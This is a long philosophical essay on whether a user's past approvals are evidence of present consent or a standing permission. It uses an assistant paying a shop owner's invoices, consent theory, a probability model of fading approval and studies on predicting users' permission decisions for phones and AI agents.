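# Whether past approvals are evidence of present consent or a standing grant

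## What an approval does and two ways to read a history of them

People who act on behalf of others often keep a record of what those others have agreed to. A bookkeeper knows which bills the owner has approved, and a software agent may log every action its user has allowed. When a similar act comes up, the bookkeeper or agent has to decide whether the earlier approvals cover it or whether to ask again. On one view, those approvals are evidence of what the person wants now, and new information can outweigh them. On another, they created a permission that lasts until the person withdraws it.

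Suppose Rosa owns a shop and an assistant pays her suppliers. The assistant has brought her eleven invoices from one supplier, each for less than 400 pounds, and each time she has looked at the invoice and approved it. A twelfth invoice of the same kind and size is now due. May the assistant pay it without asking her?

If nothing has changed since the approvals, both views may lead to the same payment. They can lead to different decisions when something changes, because a change can weaken the evidence of present consent without withdrawing a standing permission.

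### Approval, permission and the power to permit

Here, an approval is a person's yes to a proposed act that needs their permission. That person is the user, in this case Rosa, and the agent is the assistant, which may be human or software. The approval history is the record of the user's earlier approvals and refusals, though Rosa's contains no refusals.

An approval is an event that ends as soon as Rosa has spoken. It can create a permission, which is a condition in which the assistant may pay without wronging Rosa. People often use one word for both, so the two are easy to confuse. But when someone says that an approval from March still stands, they can only be referring to the permission.

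Philosophers discuss this step as consent. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties. The assistant has a duty not to spend Rosa's money without her permission, and her approval lifts that duty for the invoice in front of her. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is fundamentally a state of mind or an outward act, but an approval is always an outward act. *The Power of Consent* (Healey 2016) gives three main reasons why consent can fail: the giver may lack the power to permit the act, may not be acting voluntarily, or may know too little about what they are consenting to.

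Healey builds on the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into a few elements. A claim is a right that someone else do or not do something, and that person has the matching duty. A liberty is the absence of a duty. A power is the ability to change claims, duties and liberties, and an immunity is protection against another person's power. Rosa has a claim that the assistant not spend her money unasked. When she approves an invoice, she uses a power to remove the assistant's duty not to pay it, so the assistant is at liberty to pay. The assistant has no such power over Rosa's claims, so it cannot widen the permission by deciding that a wider one would be convenient.

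Healey points out that the ability to alter rights by one's own act is still too broad a notion for the purpose. Moving to another city changes the taxes a person owes, but we wouldn't call the move an exercise of authority over taxes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a narrower notion, which he called a normative power. On his definition, an act exercises such a power when people recognise it as changing what someone may or must do, and one possible justification for recognising it is that people generally perform acts of that type only if they want the change. Rosa's "yes, pay it" qualifies because she has hardly any other reason to say it, whereas people may not complain about last month's bank statement for all sorts of reasons, so their silence doesn't qualify. Murphy argues against natural normative powers, which people supposedly hold apart from any social convention, in *If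 You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* (2025).

The scope of a permission is the set of acts it covers. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, similarly defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission already given. Healey treats the ability to revoke as a normative power in itself, because revoking restores the duty that the permission had lifted. A permission can also end without anyone revoking it. The permission to pay the seventh invoice, for example, ends once the assistant has paid it.

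### Three things the record could be

Rosa's record could be a list of eleven permissions, each for one act and now used up. In that case nothing in it permits the twelfth payment, and an assistant who needs permission has to ask. The record could instead reflect a single standing grant, which is a permission that covers a kind of act over time, such as paying this supplier's invoices when they are under 400 pounds. Or it could be evidence of what Rosa wants, just as eleven orders of black coffee are evidence of how a customer likes it.

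The line between permission for one act and permission for a kind of act is less sharp than it looks. In *The Scope of Consent*, an essay with the same title as Dougherty's book, Manson points out that consent always concerns a type of act. If an owner agrees to let a friend borrow a camera, the consent covers the borrowing whether the friend wears a tie with eagles on it or one with beagles, although these would be two distinct acts. Manson compares this to a request for five red apples, which leaves open which apples the shopkeeper brings but rules out green ones. In the same way, Rosa's yes to the seventh invoice left open whether the assistant would pay in the morning or the afternoon. It was permission for one act only in the sense that one payment used it up.

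So whether the twelfth invoice is covered depends on what kind of invoice Rosa permitted, and the record alone isn't enough to determine that. The eleven invoices all came from one supplier and were below 400 pounds, but Rosa also saw each one before it was paid. If seeing them first was part of what she permitted, no invoice she hasn't seen can qualify.

Reading the record as data, by contrast, is compatible with either of the other descriptions. Lawyers distinguish operative facts, which change a legal relation, from evidential facts, which give some ground for inferring that another fact holds. When the parties exchange a signed contract, they change their legal relation that day. If one of them produces the contract in court a year later, it only helps to prove what they did. Similarly, each entry in Rosa's log proves that she once used her power, and may also give the assistant some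 evidence of her present wishes, whether or not any permission survives.

### Where the evidence reading and the grant reading part

The evidence reading is the view that past approvals only indicate whether the user is willing now. The grant reading is the view that a past approval created a permission that lasts until the user revokes it or the agent uses it up. Each approval can be both evidence of willingness and an exercise of the power to give permission, so that distinction does not sum up the dispute.

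An example in Manson's *Permissive Consent* (2016) shows why a sensible evidence reading cannot deny the power altogether. A patient signs a consent form, and the surgeon thanks her and promises to take that information into account when deciding whether it is permissible to treat her. The reply is absurd because a competent patient has the final say about whether to lift the bar on touching her body. Rosa's yes to the seventh invoice was final in the same way, so the assistant did not have to weigh it against other signs of what she might want.

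The grant reading needs evidence just as much, because someone has to work out what the permission covers. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) quotes Dougherty's principle in full. The principle requires that the person is giving consent now, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it. The available evidence, together with whatever a properly careful inquiry would add, must also sufficiently support the interpretation that they intend the consent to apply to the act in question. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a friend who has permission to stay in Woodard's summer house and wonders whether the dog may come too. The friend can consider the conventions about such invitations, what she knows of her host, and their previous exchanges.

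Past dealings therefore count as evidence on both readings, either of what Rosa wants today (the evidence reading) or of what she permitted when she said yes (the grant reading). The two readings disagree about whether her eleven approvals also authorized paying the twelfth invoice. If they did, the assistant already has her permission, however she feels now, unless she revokes it. If they did not, the record can at most help the assistant predict what she would say, and whether a good prediction is enough to justify payment is a separate question.

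There is no agreed account of what determines the scope of a permission. Woodard sets out three candidates. A permission might cover the acts the giver intended to permit, the acts she successfully communicated that she was permitting, or the acts that the evidence supports reading her as permitting. When Rosa approved the first invoice, she may have had no view about a twelfth. That would count heavily against a standing grant on the intention account, but on the evidential account, the way she and the assistant have always worked might still support one.

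Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle merges two questions, whether there was consent and whether the other person had checked properly. Suppose a neighbour asks to have a few friends over in someone's yard, and a train drowns out the owner's "yes". Ichikawa holds that the owner did consent, so a neighbour who goes ahead without checking is careless with the owner's rights but does not violate them. The distinction is useful for Rosa's assistant, who may have permission but still need to ask her a quick question if the record leaves the scope of that permission in doubt.

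The table compares how the two readings apply to the next act. In its second row, a "defeater" is information that removes the support an earlier approval gave, either by suggesting that consent is now absent or by showing that the approval is unreliable.

| | Evidence reading | Grant reading |
|---|---|---|
| What a past approval does | Makes it more likely that Rosa is willing now | Permits the next act, if that act is within scope |
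| What ends its effect | Any sufficiently strong defeater | Revocation, or using the permission up |
| What passing time does | Weakens it gradually | Nothing by itself, unless the permission had a time limit, stated or understood |
| Who bears the risk of error | The assistant, who may misjudge what Rosa wants | Rosa, for acts within scope; the assistant, for misjudging the scope |

The difference in the second row shows up in ordinary remarks. If Rosa grumbles that the supplier has become expensive, she is less likely to approve the twelfth invoice, and on the evidence reading the assistant has to take that into account. But she probably hasn't revoked anything. Ichikawa similarly says that a host who yawns and says it is getting late is expressing a preference, which is not typically a withdrawal of consent.

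On the grant reading, a permission can still lapse without being revoked. Manson imagines someone who asks for a kiss, hears an eager yes, then leaves the room and comes back twenty years later to claim it. The claim would be ridiculous even if nobody had revoked the yes. Manson attributes this to the shared background knowledge people use to fill in what they leave unsaid, which tells them that a yes to a kiss means a kiss now. A permission to pay invoices may also have an unspoken time limit, though a far less obvious one.

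The row on risk draws on Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, which imagines a world without consent, where a surgeon may operate on a patient only if the patient really wants the operation. A surgeon who acts on a sincere request there still risks acting wrongly, because patients can be mistaken about their own wishes, and their assurances only make a mistake less likely. Valid consent lets the patient take on that risk. In the shop, if the record is only evidence and Rosa no longer wants to use the supplier, the assistant has spent her money without permission, however reasonable its guess was. If she made a standing grant and forgot to withdraw it, she bears the loss.

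### Eleven approvals and one click on "always allow"

Suppose Rosa's payment software had offered her "allow once" and "always allow" at the first invoice, and she had clicked "always allow" for this supplier and for sums up to 400 pounds. The assistant would then have no pattern to interpret. People have little reason to click "always allow" except to permit later acts without being asked again, so the click passes Raz's test for the later payments as well as the first. The evidence reading is least plausible here, and an assistant who treated the click as one more clue to Rosa's wishes would resemble the surgeon with the signed form. Some questions of scope would remain, such as whether the click covers an invoice that asks for payment into a new bank account.

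Eleven clicks on "allow once" are harder to interpret. They show that Rosa was consistently willing to pay this supplier, but also that she could have made a standing grant each time and did not, perhaps because she wanted to see each bill or never noticed the other button.

British payment law makes a similar distinction between consent to a single payment and consent to a series. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to that payment or to a series that includes it. The payer must give consent in the form agreed with the payment provider. The payer can generally withdraw consent to a series at any time, after which future payments in the series no longer count as authorised. Under these rules, a bank could not send a twelfth payment simply because the customer had ordered eleven like it. The rules do not govern Rosa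 and her assistant, who may have a looser understanding.

### Three harder versions of the case

In one variant, Rosa approved the eleventh invoice seven months ago and has said nothing about the supplier since. On the evidence reading, the assistant has to ask how quickly a shop owner's wishes about suppliers go out of date. On the grant reading, her silence means she has revoked nothing, and the assistant has to ask whether this sort of permission was ever meant to last so long.

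In another, Rosa misread the supplier's name. She thought the invoices came from a different firm, one she has dealt with for years, and approved all eleven. Her approvals are therefore weak evidence of her attitude to the actual supplier. Whether they permitted anything depends on how much a person must know for consent to be valid. Manson notes that a patient who agrees to give blood need not know that the syringe was made in Scotland, and that a person can consent to something they would have refused had they known all the facts. The payee's name seems more important than where a syringe was made, but Rosa had the right name in front of her, and the assistant had no reason to suspect that she had misread it.

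In the last case, Rosa approved invoices only on evenings after good sales, which is when the assistant happened to bring them to her. The twelfth invoice falls due after a bad week. The record is lopsided as data because it includes no decisions she made after poor sales. The approvals may still all be valid as permissions, since consent given on a whim or in high spirits still counts.

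## Past approvals as evidence of what the user wants now

The main support for the evidence reading comes from theories that treat consent as a state of mind. If they are right, Rosa was reporting her state of mind when she said "yes" to the seventh invoice. That report may have been careless or mistaken when she made it, or it may have gone out of date since. The assistant has eleven such reports, but it needs to know what she wants today.

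### Consent as a state of mind

In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of the legal scholar Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*, Hurd (2005) argues that consent must be a state of mind. On her view, consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party because it is an exercise of a person's autonomous will, and willing and choosing are states of mind.

Theorists who accept this disagree about which state of mind it is. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) describes three answers. For Hurd, to consent is to intend that the other person do the act. For the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, it is to waive one's right to complain about the act. For Westen, it is to acquiesce, in a broad sense that covers a person who simply wants the act, prefers it on balance in her circumstances, or cares so little that she is willing to leave it to others. This breadth matters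 in the shop because Rosa can hardly intend the payment of an invoice she has never heard of, but she could easily be content to let the assistant deal with it.

On all three accounts, the words "yes, pay it" are separate from the consent they express. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that an outward sign is evidence of consent but does not constitute it. Hurd supports the same conclusion with cases in which the sign occurs without the state of mind, or the state of mind without the sign. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may call out "yes" involuntarily. In an American case from 1891, a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, but Hurd says she did not realise that she was about to get an injection. Conversely, a person who can neither speak nor move may welcome a touch without being able to show it.

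Timing is another reason to distinguish the two. In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig imagines two friends who can communicate only by post. One writes to ask if he can come to stay. The other reads the letter on Monday and posts a welcoming reply that evening, which arrives on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that the host consented on Monday and the guest only found out on Wednesday. An entry in Rosa's log is like that reply, except that the assistant may read it months later.

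Philosophers dispute these theories. Dougherty holds that consent, like a promise, requires both an attitude and its communication. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with him about promises but not about consent. Keiser argues that both sides are partly right, because attitudes and behaviour can each create a permission, depending on the context. If Keiser is right, Rosa's approvals could sometimes create a permission as well as being evidence of what she wants.

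### Which moment counts

Even if consent is a state of mind, the evidence reading needs another premise. That view of consent implies that Rosa's attitude in March made the March payment permissible. We also need to assume that her attitude in October is what counts for an October payment before we can conclude that her March approval is only evidence about that payment.

That premise is more natural for some states of mind than for others. Westen describes acquiescence as a felt willingness, and feelings come and go. An intention is steadier. If Rosa decided in January to keep the supplier until the end of the year, she still intends that in June, even on a day when the supplier annoys her. A waiver might be steadier still, since she could make it once, in her own mind, and it would last until she changed it. That would amount to a private version of the grant reading. An approval is a sign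 of consent on all three accounts, but they may differ on whether consent ends when her willingness does. The evidence reading ties consent to present willingness, and the rest of this section follows it.

Ichikawa's neighbour, who went ahead without hearing the owner's "yes", was careless but violated nobody's rights. According to Hurd, the doctor in the vaccination case did violate the woman's rights, but he had an excuse because he had good grounds for thinking she agreed. A strong history of approvals can therefore protect the assistant from blame even if Rosa privately no longer wanted to use the supplier.

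### Two ways an approval can lose its force

Suppose the assistant finds an email from Rosa asking a rival firm for its prices. This is a reason to think she no longer wants the current supplier. Epistemologists call such a reason a rebutting defeater. The earlier approvals keep their value as evidence, so the assistant has to weigh the email against them. If Rosa asks for rival quotes every spring and has never switched, the approvals may well outweigh the email.

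Now suppose there is no such email, but the assistant discovers that Rosa approved all eleven invoices by tapping a button without opening them. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the assistant's reason to treat the approvals as evidence of what she wants. It leaves the assistant roughly where it would have been with no record, and gives it no reason to think she dislikes the supplier.

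An approval is much stronger evidence of what Rosa wants if she reads her invoices than if she approves them without reading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before seeing any approvals, the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Rosa is willing to pay this supplier. If she reads her invoices, she might approve 98% of the ones she is willing to pay and 10% of the others, so one approval should raise the estimate to about 94%. If she doesn't read them, she might approve 98% of the ones she is willing to pay and 80% of the others, so one approval should raise it only to about 65%. More approvals may not help much, because the same habit could have produced all of them.

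There is evidence that this happens to people who supervise AI agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive from coding agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. These are self-reports, which may well understate the carelessness.

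Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. But a long run of approvals can come from trust rather than fatigue, and the two look the same in a log. Some of their interviewees had become more willing to grant permissions because the agent had served them well, and 57% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor.

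An agent can't tell careful approval from approval without reading unless it has other information, such as whether the user opened the document first. Refusals also help. If Rosa had turned down two invoices from other suppliers because the totals were wrong, the assistant would know that she reads what she approves. Her record contains no refusals, so she may have read every invoice carefully or approved them all without reading.

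### How an approval fades

An approval can also lose force when the assistant has learned nothing new, simply because Rosa has had time to change her mind. A small model makes this precise. Assume that at any moment Rosa is either willing or unwilling for the assistant to pay this supplier, and that she switches between the two at random. Let *a* be the monthly rate at which she switches from willing to unwilling, and *b* the rate at which she switches back. If *p* is the probability that she is willing, then *p* rises at the rate *b*(1 − *p*) and falls at the rate *ap*. Starting from *p* = 1, because she was willing at time 0, the solution is

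p(t) = q + (1 − q)e^(−rt)

where *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the share of time she spends willing in the long run, and *r* = *a* + *b* determines how quickly her attitude at time 0 stops mattering.

If *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1 a month, a spell of willingness lasts 25 months on average and a spell of unwillingness about 17 months. The probability that Rosa is still willing is about 0.82 six months after an approval. After 24 months it is about 0.64, only slightly higher than the 0.6 the assistant would assume without an approval.

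Both kinds of defeater fit into the model. If Rosa taps through her invoices, the assistant cannot be sure that she was willing even at time 0, so the curve should start lower. A starting value of 0.65 is already close to the long-run average, so the curve falls little after that. The email to the rival firm instead lowers the probability on the day the assistant reads it, and the curve continues from the new value.

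Whether 0.82 is high enough for the assistant to pay without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *c* be the burden of asking Rosa, including the interruption and the delay, and let *h* be the harm from a payment she does not want. If the assistant pays without asking, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*h*. Paying without asking is therefore better than asking only when (1 − *p*)*h* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*h*. The table sets *c* = 1 and compares a mild mistake with a serious one.

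| Months since the approval | Chance that Rosa is willing | Expected cost of acting unasked if h = 5 | Expected cost of acting unasked if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 28 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 1.82 | 36 |

If a mistake is 5 times as bad as asking, the assistant should act only when the probability that Rosa would approve is above 0.8. The probability stays above 0.8 for just under seven months after her last approval, so in the variant where she approved the last invoice seven months ago, acting and asking are almost equally good. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the probability has to be above 0.99, and the assistant should start asking again after about eight days. If a mistake is less than 2.5 times as bad, the assistant never needs to ask, because even the long-run average of 0.6 is high enough.

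How long the assistant can rely on an approval therefore depends on the payment. The same approval may be good for seven months when the assistant is paying a small bill that the supplier would refund, but for only about a week when it is sending money that Rosa could never recover.

The model assumes that Rosa answers truthfully and carefully when the assistant asks. It omits the option of leaving the invoice unpaid, which has its own drawbacks. It also treats the burden of a question as fixed, although the survey of practitioners suggests that each extra request may make later answers less careful. An assistant that asks about everything can therefore end up with worse evidence than one that asks only when it matters.

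### What the ten earlier approvals add

Rosa approved eleven invoices, but only the last approval appears in the formula. Once the assistant knows she was willing at time 0, her chance of switching after that depends only on *q* and *r*. If two shop owners share the same *q* and *r* and both approved an invoice yesterday, the assistant should be equally confident about both, even if one has ten earlier approvals on record and the other has none.

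The ten earlier approvals matter only because the assistant does not know *q* and *r* and has to estimate them. How much they help depends on what it is trying to rule out. Suppose the invoices came a month apart and Rosa has *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. After her first approval, there is a 68% chance that she will approve the next ten. If her long-run share *q* is 0.95 instead, with the same *r*, the chance is 95%. An unbroken run is likely either way, so it does little to distinguish someone who is nearly always willing from someone who is willing for two years and then unwilling for more than a year. Monthly approvals are so close together, compared with the pace of such changes, that they amount to repeated readings of the same state.

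The run of approvals is much better evidence against rapid change in Rosa's wishes. If her spells of willingness lasted about five weeks on average and *q* were still 0.6, she would have about a 1.4% chance of approving ten more invoices in a row. The assistant can therefore be fairly confident that her wishes do not change from month to month.

On the evidence reading, a long record of approvals gives an agent some latitude only to the extent that it supports an estimate of how settled the user's wishes are. If all the approvals came on evenings after good sales, the estimate holds only for evenings like those.

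### How well earlier decisions predict later ones

Researchers have tested this kind of inference on real decisions, first with phones and more recently with AI agents. Since version 6.0, Android has asked the user the first time an app requests a sensitive type of data, such as location, and has then applied that answer to the app's later requests, in effect treating one yes as a standing grant. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often such a grant matches what the user would say later.

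Wijesekera and colleagues gave 131 people a modified version of Android for about a month. Roughly once a day, participants answered a prompt about whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. They wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they were asked about. Reusing a person's first answer for later requests by the same app for the same type of data would have been right about 84% of the time. The researchers point out that because apps request sensitive data every few seconds, an error rate of around 15% would mean thousands of privacy violations per user per day.

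The average also combines people who behaved very differently. About half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and for them the first answer was right 93% of the time. That is partly true by definition, since someone who always refuses will always agree with their first refusal. For the rest, whose answers varied, the first answer was right only 64% of the time. Their answers depended on the situation, particularly whether the app was visible on the screen when it made the request. Someone might share their location with a map app while using it to find a street but not while it runs in the background. Elapsed time had little to do with it, as the study lasted only six weeks.

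Wijesekera and colleagues then trained a classifier on the situation, the user's earlier answers in similar situations, and other users' answers. After a new user had answered twelve questions, it predicted their later answers with 96.8% accuracy. The app's visibility and the other app in use at the time were useful predictors, but the app's name was not. If the same holds in the shop, the assistant should give more weight to how the new invoice came about than to the supplier's name.

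Their design also has the system ask the user when it is unsure. In one analysis, they counted a prediction as confident if its estimated probability was above 0.60. By the rule above, acting at 0.60 makes sense only if an unwanted act is at most two and a half times as bad as a question. That threshold may be reasonable for a phone that would otherwise interrupt its owner constantly, but it would be a poor one for payments. For ten of the 131 participants, the classifier made at least some predictions below this threshold, and its median accuracy for them was only about 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that asking such people more questions might not help, either because they answer at random or because their reasons depend on something the phone does not record.

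### Predicting permissions for AI agents

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States, who spent about 18 minutes on a website training an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant considered 20 tasks, presented as short descriptions of invented situations, in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each task, they decided which of their data the assistant could share with the tools it needed. They could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the tasks, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

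The predictor combined two methods. A language model used the person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as their age group and how much they valued privacy. A second system found participants with similar records and inferred the missing decisions from theirs. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When Wu and colleagues kept only the predictions with the highest confidence, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests. An agent that relied on them alone would still have to ask about the rest.

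Predictions were clearly more accurate when they used the person's own past decisions. Accuracy was 66.9% without them, 10.8 percentage points higher with decisions from one to four earlier tasks, and 85.1% with the full history. The 66.9% is a weak baseline, because always predicting "yes" would have been right 69% of the time (5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were approvals). A predictor that knew a person's age, education and attitude to privacy, but none of their decisions, did slightly worse than always predicting "yes".

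For an agent deciding whether to act, the relevant measure is how often the user agrees when the system predicts that they will, rather than overall accuracy. With the full history, that figure was 92.8%, which leaves a 7.2% chance that the act is unwanted. By the same rule as before, acting without asking is worthwhile if a mistake is less than about 14 times as bad as a question. The predictor would be good enough where *h* = 5, but far from it where *h* = 100.

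Wu and colleagues also trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. These made up fewer than half of the answers about data that the tasks required; in the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the predictor works for people who have already settled on a policy, and Rosa's single approvals may be more like the answers the researchers left out.

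*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the size of the benefit is fairly typical. The researchers asked 169 people whether they would be comfortable with various ways of sharing a piece of private information. Each person judged up to ten situations, with nine versions of the message in each, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identifying. Given a person's answers for six earlier situations, the best of twelve language models predicted the answers for a new one with 72.45% accuracy. The earlier answers improved accuracy by up to 11.41 percentage points.

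This looks much worse than 85.1%, but the participants said yes almost exactly half the time, so a constant answer would have been right only about 50% of the time. In both studies, the best predictor made roughly half as many errors as always predicting "yes" would have. The accuracy figures differ largely because participants in the two studies said yes at different rates, so the accuracy a company advertises for its permission system is hard to interpret without knowing how often its users say yes.

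More history did not help every model that Guo and colleagues tested. The strongest became steadily more accurate as the number of earlier situations rose from four to six, but some smaller ones became slightly less accurate. The stronger models also did better when they could read descriptions of the earlier situations, while several smaller ones did just as well with only labels for how detailed and how identifying each message was. Even a capable agent would miss much of what it could have learned if its log recorded only "approved" eleven times.

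General facts about a person are a poor substitute for their past decisions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models the demographics, technology experience and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 people, but none of their earlier data-sharing decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of their answers. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure can't be compared with accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Flemings and Annavaram also found that people's stated attitudes were often not the best predictor of what they did. Rosa, for example, may describe herself as careful with money and still approve every invoice.

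### When the approvals are themselves mistakes

These accuracy figures compare predictions with people's answers, and people do not always answer as they would on reflection. Wu and colleagues found that 97% of their participants agreed at least once to share data that the task did not require. They call this over-permissioning, and it was much more common than withholding required data. When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A predictor trained on such approvals would learn the mistakes along with the preferences, and repeating a mistake would raise its measured accuracy.

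However, some of this sharing may not have been a mistake. Even when participants correctly recognised that data was unnecessary, they agreed to share it more than a third of the time. The most extreme case was the name of an online workspace, which they shared needlessly in 88.9% of instances. They withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases, even though this sometimes made the task fail. People seem to guard what they consider sensitive and care little about the rest. On Westen's account, indifference can be a form of consent, so an approval that looks careless to a security researcher may still accurately reflect the user's attitude.

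The vignettes add to the uncertainty because participants weren't sharing real data or working to a deadline. They had also just answered questions about privacy and read a warning that the assistant might collect too much, both of which probably made them more cautious than they would be at work. The phone study used real requests on people's own phones, but refusing one had no effect. Participants might have refused less often if a refusal had stopped an app from working.

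How fast approvals go out of date is the least tested part of the evidence reading. An 18-minute study cannot measure *r*, and a six-week study can detect only quick changes. Shukla (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents and found that the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time. But the survey does not give a rate, and without one the assistant cannot tell whether Rosa's approval from seven months ago is still good evidence or almost worthless. Even a reliable prediction that she would say yes might not give the assistant permission to pay.

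## Why predicting consent may not be the same as having it

Suppose the assistant becomes so good at predicting Rosa's answers that it is wrong about only one invoice in a thousand. It may still lack her permission to pay the twelfth. The argument has three premises:

1. Acting on what belongs to another person requires that person's permission.
2. The permission is hers to give.
3. Predicting that she would give it is different from her giving it.

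If all three premises are true, a prediction cannot make the payment permissible. A better predictor would not help, because none of the premises depends on the prediction's accuracy.

### The borrowed pen

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, thinks someone who needs a pen may borrow one from an absent friend's desk without permission, because friends may sometimes make minor use of each other's property without consent. If he is right, acting on what belongs to another person does not always require permission.

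Whether a friend may borrow a pen without asking seems to depend on the friendship and the low stakes, as well as on the prediction that the owner would say yes. A stranger with excellent data about the owner could be equally sure of a yes, but seems less entitled to walk in and take the pen. The friend should probably ask before borrowing the owner's car, even if a yes is just as certain. The prediction still has some weight, because a friend who knows that the owner hates lending pens should not take this one.

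Some people would say instead that friends have an unspoken standing permission to use each other's pens. That would leave the premise intact, since the friend would have permission. Either way, the case offers little help with a 400-pound invoice that Rosa has always approved herself, though it might help with a rounding difference of a few pence.

The premise that permission is Rosa's to give also needs a qualification, because she can share that power. She might tell the assistant, "Pay whatever you think I would approve." A good prediction would then bring the twelfth invoice under her instruction, but the permission would still come from the instruction. The assistant could not supply that instruction by predicting that Rosa would be happy to give it, since that would again put a prediction in place of a permission.

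Everyday purchases show the difference between predicting a yes and receiving one. A café owner who knows that a regular always orders black coffee can start making it when he walks in, but she can't charge his card for a coffee he has not ordered, however sure she is that he would have.

### If willingness is already consent

Theorists who treat consent as a state of mind can accept all this and still defend the assistant. They can say that if Rosa is willing now, the assistant already has permission, and that if it accurately predicts that she is willing, it has a true belief that it has permission.

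A case in Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) supports the idea that consent can exist without anyone communicating it. A father watches through a security camera as his estranged son prepares to take money from the father's car. The father can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo argues that the father has consented, although the son still wrongs him by trying to take the money without asking. He concedes that people's intuitions about the case will differ.

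The father, however, has made up his mind about this particular money. Rosa hasn't seen the twelfth invoice. A prediction that she would approve it is about what she would decide if she saw it, and she may not have decided anything yet. The reply is therefore stronger if general contentment with the supplier is enough for consent, as it might be on Westen's account, than if consent requires an intention or a waiver that covers this payment.

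On this reply, the assistant also lacks permission whenever its prediction is wrong. Suppose it makes 100 payments based on predictions that are right 93% of the time, which is roughly the figure for predicted approvals in the study of AI agents' data access. If willingness is consent, about 93 payments are permissible and about seven violate Rosa's rights. Like Hurd's doctor in the vaccination case, the assistant has an excuse for those seven but not permission.

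Renzo proposes a middle position that gives evidence a larger role. In his view, full consent requires the giver to have the right state of mind and the recipient to be sensitive to it. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective and the recipient still owes the giver something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. If Rosa is willing, an assistant that pays because it has good evidence of her willingness might meet this standard, while one that pays every invoice regardless would not.

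### Who should bear the cost of a wrong prediction

Bolinger objects that if consent requires a particular state of mind, a person can say yes or sign a form without consenting, so everyone faces the same risk as the surgeon in her imagined world without consent. People also need a fair way to decide who bears the burden when a well-meant act turns out to be a violation.

Bolinger's solution is to count some observable behaviour as consent even if the person did not inwardly agree. If someone tells a flatmate to feel free to borrow the car and says where the key is, the flatmate has permission to take it, and the owner can't complain later that she spoke without thinking. Bolinger requires that people in the community generally know that the behaviour communicates consent, and that anyone who does not want to consent can avoid it without undue burden. The recipient must also take account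 of evidence that the speaker did not mean it, and look for a clearer signal when a mistake would be serious and asking is easy.

A prediction fails this test because it is not something Rosa did. She did give the eleven approvals, but they also seem to fail as signals of consent to a twelfth payment. To avoid sending that signal, she would have had to refuse bills she wanted to pay or add "just this one" each time, which few people would know they needed to do.

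Bolinger separates two kinds of mistake about consent. In a reasonable error, a person misleads someone by doing something that communicates consent, so she bears at least some responsibility for the mistake. In a rational error, the other party has good evidence of consent, but the person never gave any such signal. Bolinger's example is a doctor who receives a signed consent form from a nurse, who says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. If the doctor operates, she is blameless, but she still wrongs the patient and owes compensation. An assistant that pays the twelfth invoice because it wrongly predicted consent should likewise bear the loss.

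Bolinger argues only that an inner state cannot be necessary for consent. She leaves open whether it might be sufficient, so her argument does not refute the view that willingness is enough. Her argument is strongest when the prediction is wrong, because it explains why good evidence alone should not make Rosa bear the consequences of the mistake.

### Where the law limits the inference

Canadian criminal law restricts the inference from past to present consent in trials for sexual offences. Section 276 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) covers evidence of a complainant's past sexual activity, with the accused or anyone else. Lawyers may not use the sexual nature of that activity to suggest that she is more likely to have consented this time or is less worthy of belief. Canadian judges call these two inferences the "twin myths".

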